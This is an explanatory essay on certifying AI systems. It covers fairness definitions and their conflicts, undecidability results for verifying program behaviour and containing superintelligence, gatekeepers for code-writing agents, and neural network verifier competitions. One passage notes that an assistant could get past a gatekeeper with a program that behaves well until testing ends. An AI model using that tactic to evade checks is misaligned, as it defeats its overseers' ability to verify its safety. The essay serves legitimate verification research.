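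A small example shows how these conditions conflict. Let z be a person's group, coded as 0 or 1, and let y be the result of a fair coin toss, also coded as 0 or 1. Let u be 0 if y and z are equal and 1 if they differ. One program receives y, u and z, and outputs 0 if u and z are equal and 1 if they differ. The program computes its output directly from z, so under the first condition, it uses the attribute.

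But a second program can calculate z from y and u and then do the same thing as the first, so by the second condition it uses the attribute too. Its output, however, always equals y. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, it reports a coin toss and ignores u, and under the last two conditions such a program does not use the attribute.

Datta and colleagues therefore examine how a program performs its calculation. This requires access to the program, and two programs that always make the same decisions can receive different verdicts. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, proves that its algorithm finds every instance of proxy use, as defined for the kinds of program it covers, and that a second algorithm can remove an instance that people consider inappropriate. The researchers tested the method on decision trees, linear models and random forests, which combine many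 decision trees. They acknowledge that it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. A neural network could plausibly use an attribute in this way.

The method also leaves people to decide whether using a proxy is justified, because the definition of proxy use provides no test for that. A lender, for example, may have a good reason to consider income even if income reveals something about sex. A certificate that a model does not take ethnicity as an input remains valid when the model uses proxies for ethnicity, but a bank can't conclude from it that the model does not discriminate.

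### Counterfactual fairness

Another response to proxies is to ask what would have happened to the same person if they had belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner and colleagues, calls a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same in that case. Let A be the attribute, X the person's other features and Ŷ(a′) the decision they would have received if A had been a′. The condition is

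P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every alternative value a′. Both sides concern someone whose actual features are x and a. Unlike non-use, this definition allows the person's other features to change if the attribute affects them.

Suppose the bank deletes the term 0.1a from the loan model, and let a = 1 stand for women. A woman with income 0.7 and debt 0.55 scores 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, so the model refuses her. Whether this is counterfactually fair depends on why female applicants have more debt:

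- If being a woman led her to borrow 0.1 more than she would have as a man, her debt as a man would have been 0.45. She would have scored 0.25 and got the loan, so the decision is unfair.
- If sex has no effect on borrowing, but the bank advertises mainly to heavily indebted women, her debt as a man would still have been 0.55. The model would still have refused her, so the decision is fair.

The network is the same in both cases, and the bank's records could be too, so examining the network cannot settle the question. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) states that applying counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how the attribute and the other features affect one another. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that the definition refers to the true causal model, but in practice people must fit an approximation. *The Use and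 Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that somebody must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

Once people have chosen a causal model, a proof may again be possible. For the first explanation, a verifier could compare two copies of the loan model, giving the second copy 0.1 more debt than the first. It would flag the woman's case as a violation. If it found no violations in another loan model, that would prove the model counterfactually fair, assuming the causal model is correct, much like a proof of bounded harm against a world model.

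*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) explains that one way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the attribute does not affect. Under the first explanation, the bank could subtract 0.1 from women's debts before scoring them. The woman would then score 0.25 and get the loan. But a man with the same income and recorded debt would still score 0.1 and be refused, so the corrected model violates non-use. "Sex should not matter" can therefore mean two different requirements, and no single loan model of this kind meets both.

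Tumlin and colleagues give their test the same name as the causal definition, which makes the difference easy to miss. Their test changes only the sensitive attribute, so it matches the causal definition only if that attribute has no effect on the other inputs.

### Who counts as similar

Consistency depends on a measure of similarity, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best available approximation "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach object that this hides the hardest part, because people disagree about which similarities matter and some of them are personal or subjective. They make the same criticism of later work by Joseph and colleagues, which assumes that each candidate's true quality can be calculated accurately.

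Suppose a university compares two applicants. One has a grade average of 3.5 from a school where the average is 3.3, and the other has 3.2 from a school where it is 3.0. Their raw grades differ by 0.3, but each is 0.2 above their school's average, so they are equally good compared with their schoolmates.

A model that scores raw grades can be consistent by the first measure but violate the second, because it gives these two applicants different scores. A model that scores grades relative to the school average can violate the first measure, because it gives different scores to two applicants who both have a 3.3 but whose schools have different averages. Proving that a model is consistent can't establish which comparison is fair, and that may be what the applicants are arguing about.

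A dishonest designer could even choose a distance measure that guarantees the model passes. If the distance between two people is the difference between the scores the model gives them, every model satisfies Dwork's condition with L = 1. A certificate of consistency therefore has no meaning unless it states the measure, and has little if the designer chose the measure after seeing the model.

This problem comes from how people choose the specification, and institutions can address it. A university could consult applicants and schools, publish a measure and require every model to satisfy it. Some people would still object to the measure, but a proof would show that the university had applied it to everyone. That is a narrower claim than saying the university treats all similar applicants alike.

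### Fairness measures that conflict

Some demands for fairness are each reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Wing cites work by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showing that some notions of fairness are incompatible.

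Chouldechova's result follows from counting people. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let v be the tool's precision, the share of people it labels high risk who do reoffend, and let m be its miss rate, the share of reoffenders it fails to label. Among N people, the tool correctly labels

N × p × (1 − m)

reoffenders. Precision v means that for every v people with a correct high-risk label, 1 − v people have a wrong one. The number of wrong labels is therefore N × p × (1 − m) × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

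false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or never flags a reoffender.

For example, suppose the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and the tool has a precision of 80 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent in both groups. For 1,000 people in each group:

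| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Others labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Others not labelled | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive a high-risk label in the first group as in the second. A designer can make the false positive rates equal, but only by making something else unequal:

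| Kept equal in both groups | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate 20%, false positive rate 20% | Precision 80% | Precision 50% |
| Precision 80%, false positive rate 5% | Miss rate 80% | Miss rate 20% |

In the first row, a high-risk label means an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in one group but 50 per cent in the other. In the second row, the tool misses most of the reoffenders in the first group. Better training can reduce the errors, but it cannot make all three measures equal across the groups while their base rates differ and the tool labels some people high-risk who do not reoffend.

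Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 30 per cent of the people who receive a score of 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. A tool can satisfy all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

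The proof is short. Let s be the average score of reoffenders and t the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p × s + (1 − p) × t = p, and therefore t = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s).

If s is the same in both groups but p differs, t can be the same only if s = 1. In that case t = 0, so the tool predicts perfectly.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. By the formula for t, if reoffenders' scores average 0.7 in both groups and the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, non-reoffenders' scores average 0.3 in one group and 0.075 in the other. With base rates of 30 and 28 per cent, those averages are about 0.129 and 0.117, a gap that many people would accept.

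A regulator could also allow each measure to differ somewhat between groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a tool could have precision of 85 and 75 per cent and miss rates of 25 and 15 per cent. Its false positive rates would then be about 13 and 7 per cent. Every gap is at most 10 percentage points, so a tester with a large enough sample to bound each gap could certify the tool against that limit.

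Choosing among the measures is an ethical decision. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the setting. A false positive from a résumé screen means an extra interview for the employer, while a false positive in a criminal court can keep somebody in jail. Jacobs and Wallach warn that presenting the choice as a technical question hides it from the people it affects. But the mathematics can also clarify the choice by showing how much each group gains or loses under each option.

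The base rates may be misleading. COMPAS counts people as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police arrest every reoffender in the first group and only 40 per cent of those in the second. The recorded base rates would be 50 and 20 per cent, as in the example. Some people counted as false positives in the second group would have reoffended without being caught. A tester could correctly certify the tool's precision in predicting arrests and still know little about its precision in predicting crime.

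The theorems rule out certain combinations of group measures, but each measure can still be certified on its own. They don't apply to monotonicity or non-use, which compare pairs of inputs. However, a model with those properties can still produce very unequal group averages, as Simpson's paradox shows. A company that certifies equal precision can make a true and useful claim. But if base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, and the company advertises its tool as simply "fair", someone can always name a reasonable measure that the tool fails.

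## Is there a general method for checking a learned system?

Bollig's proof shows that a general method exists for checking whether ReLU networks have properties such as non-use and monotonicity, and that it always stops with the right answer. Theorems from 1936 and 1953 show that no such method exists for programs in an ordinary programming language. Modern AI systems often combine a network with ordinary programs, so researchers disagree about which result matters more.

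### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses the checker to determine whether p halts when given its own text. G runs forever if the checker reports that p halts, and stops if it reports that p never halts. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker reports about it. The checker is therefore wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so no such checker can exist.

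Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost everything people want to know about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Examples include whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside a set of safe actions (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

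Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I in isolation, so that this step cannot harm anybody.
2. Carry out a specific harmful action.

The program reaches the second step only if the first one finishes, so it causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could always tell whether a program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof holds even if "harm" is defined as a specific action, such as opening a safe.

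Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, since it could run any program. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also argue from the halting problem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Both conclusions go further than the theorems, which show only that no checker is right about every program. Anyone can see that a Python program that only prints "hello" is harmless, even though Python can express any computation.

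### What finite evidence can confirm

A less ambitious checker might search for evidence and give no verdict until it finds some. People could accept such a checker if its certificates were always correct and it eventually certified every acceptable program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that for many rules, even this checker cannot exist.

In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper reads the code to decide which programs may run. The programs can express any computation and run for any length of time. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time. For example, the number of steps a program takes to open the safe can certify that it opens the safe, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and see whether the safe opens.

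The number of steps a program takes to halt can also certify that it halts. But no system of certificates can cover every program that never halts. If one did, searching for both kinds of certificate at once would eventually find one for any program, which would solve the halting problem.

Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
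|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A program that runs T on I and then opens the safe complies with the first rule exactly when T never halts on I. Certificates for all compliant programs would therefore also cover every case in which a program never halts on its input.

The second rule has the same form as non-use, with the applicant's sex as the secret. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1, and an observer sees what a program publishes but not when. Two programs show why certificates cannot cover either side:

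- One program runs T on I and then publishes the secret. If T never halts, it publishes nothing in either case, so it complies. If T halts, it breaks the rule.
- The other publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs T on I first and then publishes "0". If T never halts, only one of the two runs publishes anything, so it breaks the rule. If T halts, it complies.

Two differing decisions are enough to prove a violation in the loan model, because the model always reaches a decision. If a program may never finish, an observer waiting for the second output can't tell whether it will ever arrive.

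The third rule fails in a similar way. Consider a program that handles request number n by running T for n steps and answers only if T has not halted. It answers every request exactly when T never halts. Another program that runs T to the end before answering anything breaks the rule exactly when T never halts.

Pérez-Acle also proves which behavioural rules certificates can fully cover. These are rules for which a finite record of what the program did is enough to establish compliance, and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is such a rule, and Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form. But a program can publish the statement and then cause harm, so the rewritten requirement may be much weaker than the original.

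### A program whose safety is an open problem

In 1742, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7. Nobody has proved this, and nobody has found a counterexample, although researchers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle describes a program that does the following:

for n = 4, 6, 8, …: if n is not the sum of two primes, open the safe.

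The program is short and easy to read, and it never opens the safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, and the safe stayed closed. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001. Testing can therefore expose a false conjecture, but certifying that the Goldbach program never opens the safe requires proving Goldbach's conjecture.

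Such a program can become certifiable. The Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture about prime numbers, has an equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time. Until November 2026, nobody could have certified as safe a program that would open the safe if it found a counterexample. Levent Alpöge then released a proof of the hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how several independent checkers confirmed it. That program has now been proved safe, but no finite collection of theorems will cover all the others.

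Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, a safe program that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and opens the safe if it finds one. Opening the safe would make the program unsafe, so no such certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and the safe stays closed. People who understand this argument could extend the rules to certify this program, but the extended rules would fail to certify another safe program.

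Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose behaviour could be established. But real assistants do not write random programs, and one could get past a gatekeeper by choosing a program that behaves well until after the test ends.

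### The reply that real systems are finite

A trained network with a fixed-size input performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. It therefore cannot run an arbitrary program T to completion, so the proofs above do not apply to it. Melo and colleagues point out that a tester can run a network with an L-bit input on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check every output, which always gives the right answer eventually.

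For the loan model, with 32 bits each for income and debt, checking non-use this way would take 2⁶⁵ runs, or about 37 billion billion. Verifiers avoid most of these runs by reasoning about whole regions of inputs, but the brute-force method shows that the property is decidable.

A language model also performs a limited amount of computation for each token. It normally continues until it generates a token that marks the end of its answer. This might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An agent adds another loop, in which the model can call tools, read the results, and write and run code. If nothing limits the number of rounds or the memory available, the whole system may be able to run any program, in which case the undecidability returns. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

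Every real computer has finite memory, which makes a program's behaviour decidable if it receives no new input, but checking that behaviour can take too many steps to be feasible. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so without new input it must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps and then cycle forever. Pérez-Acle proves that any always-correct checker needs roughly 2ᵐ steps for some of these programs, and more memory than the programs themselves use. A million bits is a tiny amount of memory for a modern computer, but no computer could run 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

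A time limit has a similar drawback. If a program may run for T steps, the gatekeeper wants to know whether it will open the safe in that time. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is that it won't, and otherwise does nothing. Any checker that reaches a verdict well before the limit is wrong about the program built from it in this way. In the worst case, an always-correct check therefore takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

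### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. An algorithm can check whether a requirement holds in one fixed finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general algorithm can check whether a requirement holds in all finite systems. For example, for any particular n, running T for n steps shows whether it halts within that time, but deciding whether T is still running after n steps for every n is the halting problem again.

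Both results are correct, but they concern different questions. The method of Melo and colleagues works on any given finite network because it runs that network on every input. A bank needs to check the network it will use, and the theorem about all finite systems does not prevent that. The theorem would matter more if the network could later change into any of infinitely many others.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers update rules that turn each version of a program into the next. For some rules that can destroy a safety property, no procedure can decide for every program whether an update will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after an update.

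Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after an update, but this does not follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe. The example is undecidable because no algorithm can always tell whether the current version is safe.

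No general method can certify the future versions of systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. Suppose an agent's current version only writes down a program T and an input I, and its next version will run T on I and then open a safe that should stay shut. The current version is harmless, but the next one is harmless only if T never halts on I. No procedure can determine this for all such agents, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

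A property built into a system's design survives retraining. If a bank retrains its loan model every month without sex as an input, the decisions keep changing but every version satisfies non-use. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in also claiming that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system has stopped changing what it does. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates avoids the theorem but gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

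Using a second AI system as a supervisor raises the same issue. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to judge everything a general system might do must itself be general, and so needs its own supervisor. That applies to a supervisor that has to judge every case, but one that is allowed to require a proof can be much simpler than the system it supervises. Alpöge's proof contains 17 million lines of code, yet the programs that checked it did not need to be able to find it.

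### Ways around the theorems

Großmann notes that worst-case results do not mean every restricted system is hard to verify. A checker that is allowed to leave some programs undecided can admit only those it can prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system. Proof-carrying code instead requires whoever submits a program to supply the proof.

Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but doesn't have to. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. For example, if an assistant only has to produce programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise all of those programs and reject everything else.

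The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for every possible machine of a simple kind, using a list that admitted only machines with no instruction for the forbidden action. The list included 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state machines, but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones. A more sophisticated verifier would admit more, because it could detect when a machine never reaches its forbidden instructions.

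Another option is to limit how long a program can run. Ethereum, a network that runs programs for its users, limits the computation in each transaction, so every transaction ends. But a certificate for a limited run covers only what happens before the limit, and exact checking can still be slow.

Designers can also build the property in. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components proved to have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many certified systems, even though no method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. They also propose a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with an approved default. The filter works with a model of any size, as long as the model always halts.

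Non-use needs a slightly different filter, because a single output can't violate it. The bank could run its loan model twice for each applicant, once with each value of a, and send the application to a loan officer whenever the decisions differ. The automated result is then the same for both values of a, whatever model the bank uses, but the proof does not cover the officer's decision. For less precise demands, most of the difficulty is in specifying the filter, since somebody has to define which outputs are acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that making a property decidable does not mean the system has it.

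### What would settle the dispute for a given system

Pérez-Acle offers three questions for deciding whether the theorems about unlimited programs apply:

- Can the system submit programs that express any computation and run for an unlimited time?
- Does the rule concern what the programs do, rather than how their text looks?
- Must every verdict rest on evidence that a machine can check?

For the loan model, the answer to the first question is no, so the theorems do not rule out checking it. For a coding agent that may run any program it writes, with no time limit, under the rule "never delete customers' records", all three answers are yes, so no gatekeeper can admit every compliant program and reject every other one. The agent's operator can change the first answer to no by limiting the agent's running time, or keep the agent as it is and accept that the gatekeeper will reject some compliant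 programs.

Even if all three answers are yes, a particular agent might still be certifiable, because someone may find a proof for it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system restricted enough to certify would still be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues think a restricted superintelligence could not be useful, because solving problems such as epidemics and climate change requires unrestricted programs and information about the whole world. Melo and colleagues expect designers to build useful systems within the restrictions.

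The theorems cannot settle this, but people can gather evidence for a given system. The coding agent's operator could collect the programs the agent needs for its normal work and count how many a sound gatekeeper rejects. If the gatekeeper accepts 98 in 100 and programmers can rewrite the other two so that they pass, the agent can do its job with every program certified. If the gatekeeper rejects half and nobody can find replacements that pass, the operator has to choose between a much less useful agent and one that runs uncertified programs.

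## How large a model can present verifiers check?

A bank that checks one fixed ReLU network does not have to worry about the halting problem, but the check may still take too long. Complexity theory describes how long checks can take on the hardest possible networks, and competitions between verifiers show how long they take on networks that people have trained.

### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

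3-SAT is a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but n variables allow 2ⁿ candidates. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

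A ReLU network can encode any such formula. Let each input be a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", the unit

ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))) = ReLU(C − A − B)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units for all clauses, so it equals 1 when every clause is true.

Fractional inputs could pass this test even if the formula is unsatisfiable. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ is 1 for any formula. The network therefore has a second output, y₂, which is the sum of ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive if x is in between.

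The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Since a violation is also quick to confirm, deciding whether one exists in a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result that Großmann credits to Katz and colleagues (2017). Wurm's co-NP-completeness results for non-use and monotonicity concern the opposite task, proving that no violation exists.

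These theorems do not make every instance hard. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, because the designers know the right answers in advance. Four tools solved all of them in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Transformers that read text of any length

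Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens and use attention to select information from other positions in the sequence. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each attention step selects exactly one position. They ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, with no limit on length.

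They prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, solving it takes an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and under standard assumptions the time grows doubly exponentially. The problem is this hard because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count to 2^(2^N), which for N = 10 is a number with 309 digits. Such a transformer can reject every text shorter than that and still accept a longer one, so a verifier that examined only the shorter texts would wrongly report that it accepts nothing.

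Non-use is just as hard to check for these transformers. Any transformer T can be modified to accept a text only if the text contains the marker "she" and T accepts the rest. Replacing "she" with "he" changes the result exactly when T accepts the rest, so the modified transformer satisfies non-use only if T accepts nothing.

Real language models have a maximum text length, which makes the problem easier in theory. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the model on the offending text, so the search for one is again in NP. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as all texts that fit a pattern.

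### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Many estimates of the difficulty of such problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both came with computer-checked proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

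The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The number of steps can still be huge. If it were 2^(n/log₂ n), for example, a formula with 1,024 variables would take about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. The algorithms don't affect NP-completeness, which concerns whether a polynomial number of steps is enough, and P versus NP remains open.

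The refutation removes one argument that verification can take exponential time. The encoding above turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with 2v + c hidden units. If 3-SAT had needed exponential time, verifying some networks would have needed time exponential in the number of their hidden units. Verifying some networks may still take that long, but proving it now requires a different argument.

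The new 3-SAT algorithms do not necessarily lead to a faster verifier. The encoding turns 3-SAT problems into verification problems, but using the algorithms would require turning verification problems into 3-SAT formulas with few variables. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden ReLUs has 10,000 weights between them. A verifier that branches on the ReLUs has at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases to check. A direct translation into logic needs about 1,000 variables for each multiplication of two 32-bit numbers, or about 10 million in all. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps on n variables would need about 2⁴³⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to solve that formula, far more than branching.

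Even if someone found a compact translation, OpenAI's algorithm would not help in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its better version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

### What the 2026 competition checked

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists seven ranked tools for the previous year. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

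The overall figure combines very different problems. Almost a third of them concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple solved 46 per cent of the track. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
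| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming control | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

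The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In each problem for the 138-million-parameter network, the verifier had to determine whether small changes to one image could change its classification. Depending on the problem, the changes affected between one pixel and all 150,528. A proof therefore covers only that image and its close variants.

The vision transformers were harder to verify even though they were over a thousand times smaller. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and its output is harder to bound than a ReLU's. The designers had reduced the number of layers to two or three and removed problems that a simple method could solve. In each remaining problem, every pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Bollig says little work has been done so far on verifying transformers.

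Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because a verifier can divide the input ranges into small pieces. This should help with loan and hiring models, which often take only a few dozen numbers as input. Some problems in the database and video-streaming benchmark required monotonicity, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem in that benchmark.

### Networks trained for verification

Training can make a network easier to verify, but some cases still take too long. The competition report describes six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a method designed to make proofs easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5 per cent. Those tasks took about 35 days of computing time.

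A wider network was sometimes more accurate but harder to certify. For one pair of classifiers, widening the network raised accuracy from 83.54 to 85.37 per cent, but the share of images classified correctly and proved robust to small changes fell from 66.04 to 60.28 per cent. Timeouts rose from 6.58 to 14.33 per cent, which is more than enough to account for the fall. The wider network may therefore have been just as robust, with the verifier unable to prove it in the time allowed.

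### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for incorrect results, which include claims of a violation without a valid example:

| Tool | Penalised results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

A last-minute bug caused Agate to output invalid examples, which anyone could notice by running the network on them. False proofs are more dangerous because they come with no example to test. SobolBox can produce them by design, since it sometimes declares a property true after an extensive search finds no violation.

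The organisers usually do not know whether a property holds. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A tool that reports a false proof therefore gets full marks if every other tool also misses the violation. On the vision transformers, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's results, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties known to be false, so it was unlikely to expose an unsound tool.

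VNN-COMP includes networks with deliberately hidden violations. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on these networks, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

### Rounding errors

A proof may treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In exact arithmetic, an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1 scores 0.2 in the loan model, which meets the cutoff, and gets the loan. A computer using standard 64-bit numbers calculates 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998 and refuses the loan. For an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.3, it calculates 0.2 and approves. A proof that applicants with equal scores receive equal decisions can therefore be correct in exact arithmetic but not hold for the program the bank runs.

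Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample had to respect the input limits exactly. If its output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the organisers did not penalise the tool, but they also did not use the example to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on the software that runs the network. A verifier can also account for rounding errors when it computes its bounds, as the third-placed tool, PyRAT, does on ordinary processors.

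Companies often round a model's weights coarsely to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues tested whether weight changes as large as 8-bit rounding could cause in one layer would alter how a network classifies handwritten digits. Their verifier proved that the classification would stay the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The result was inconclusive for the other 31.

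### Checking two copies of one network

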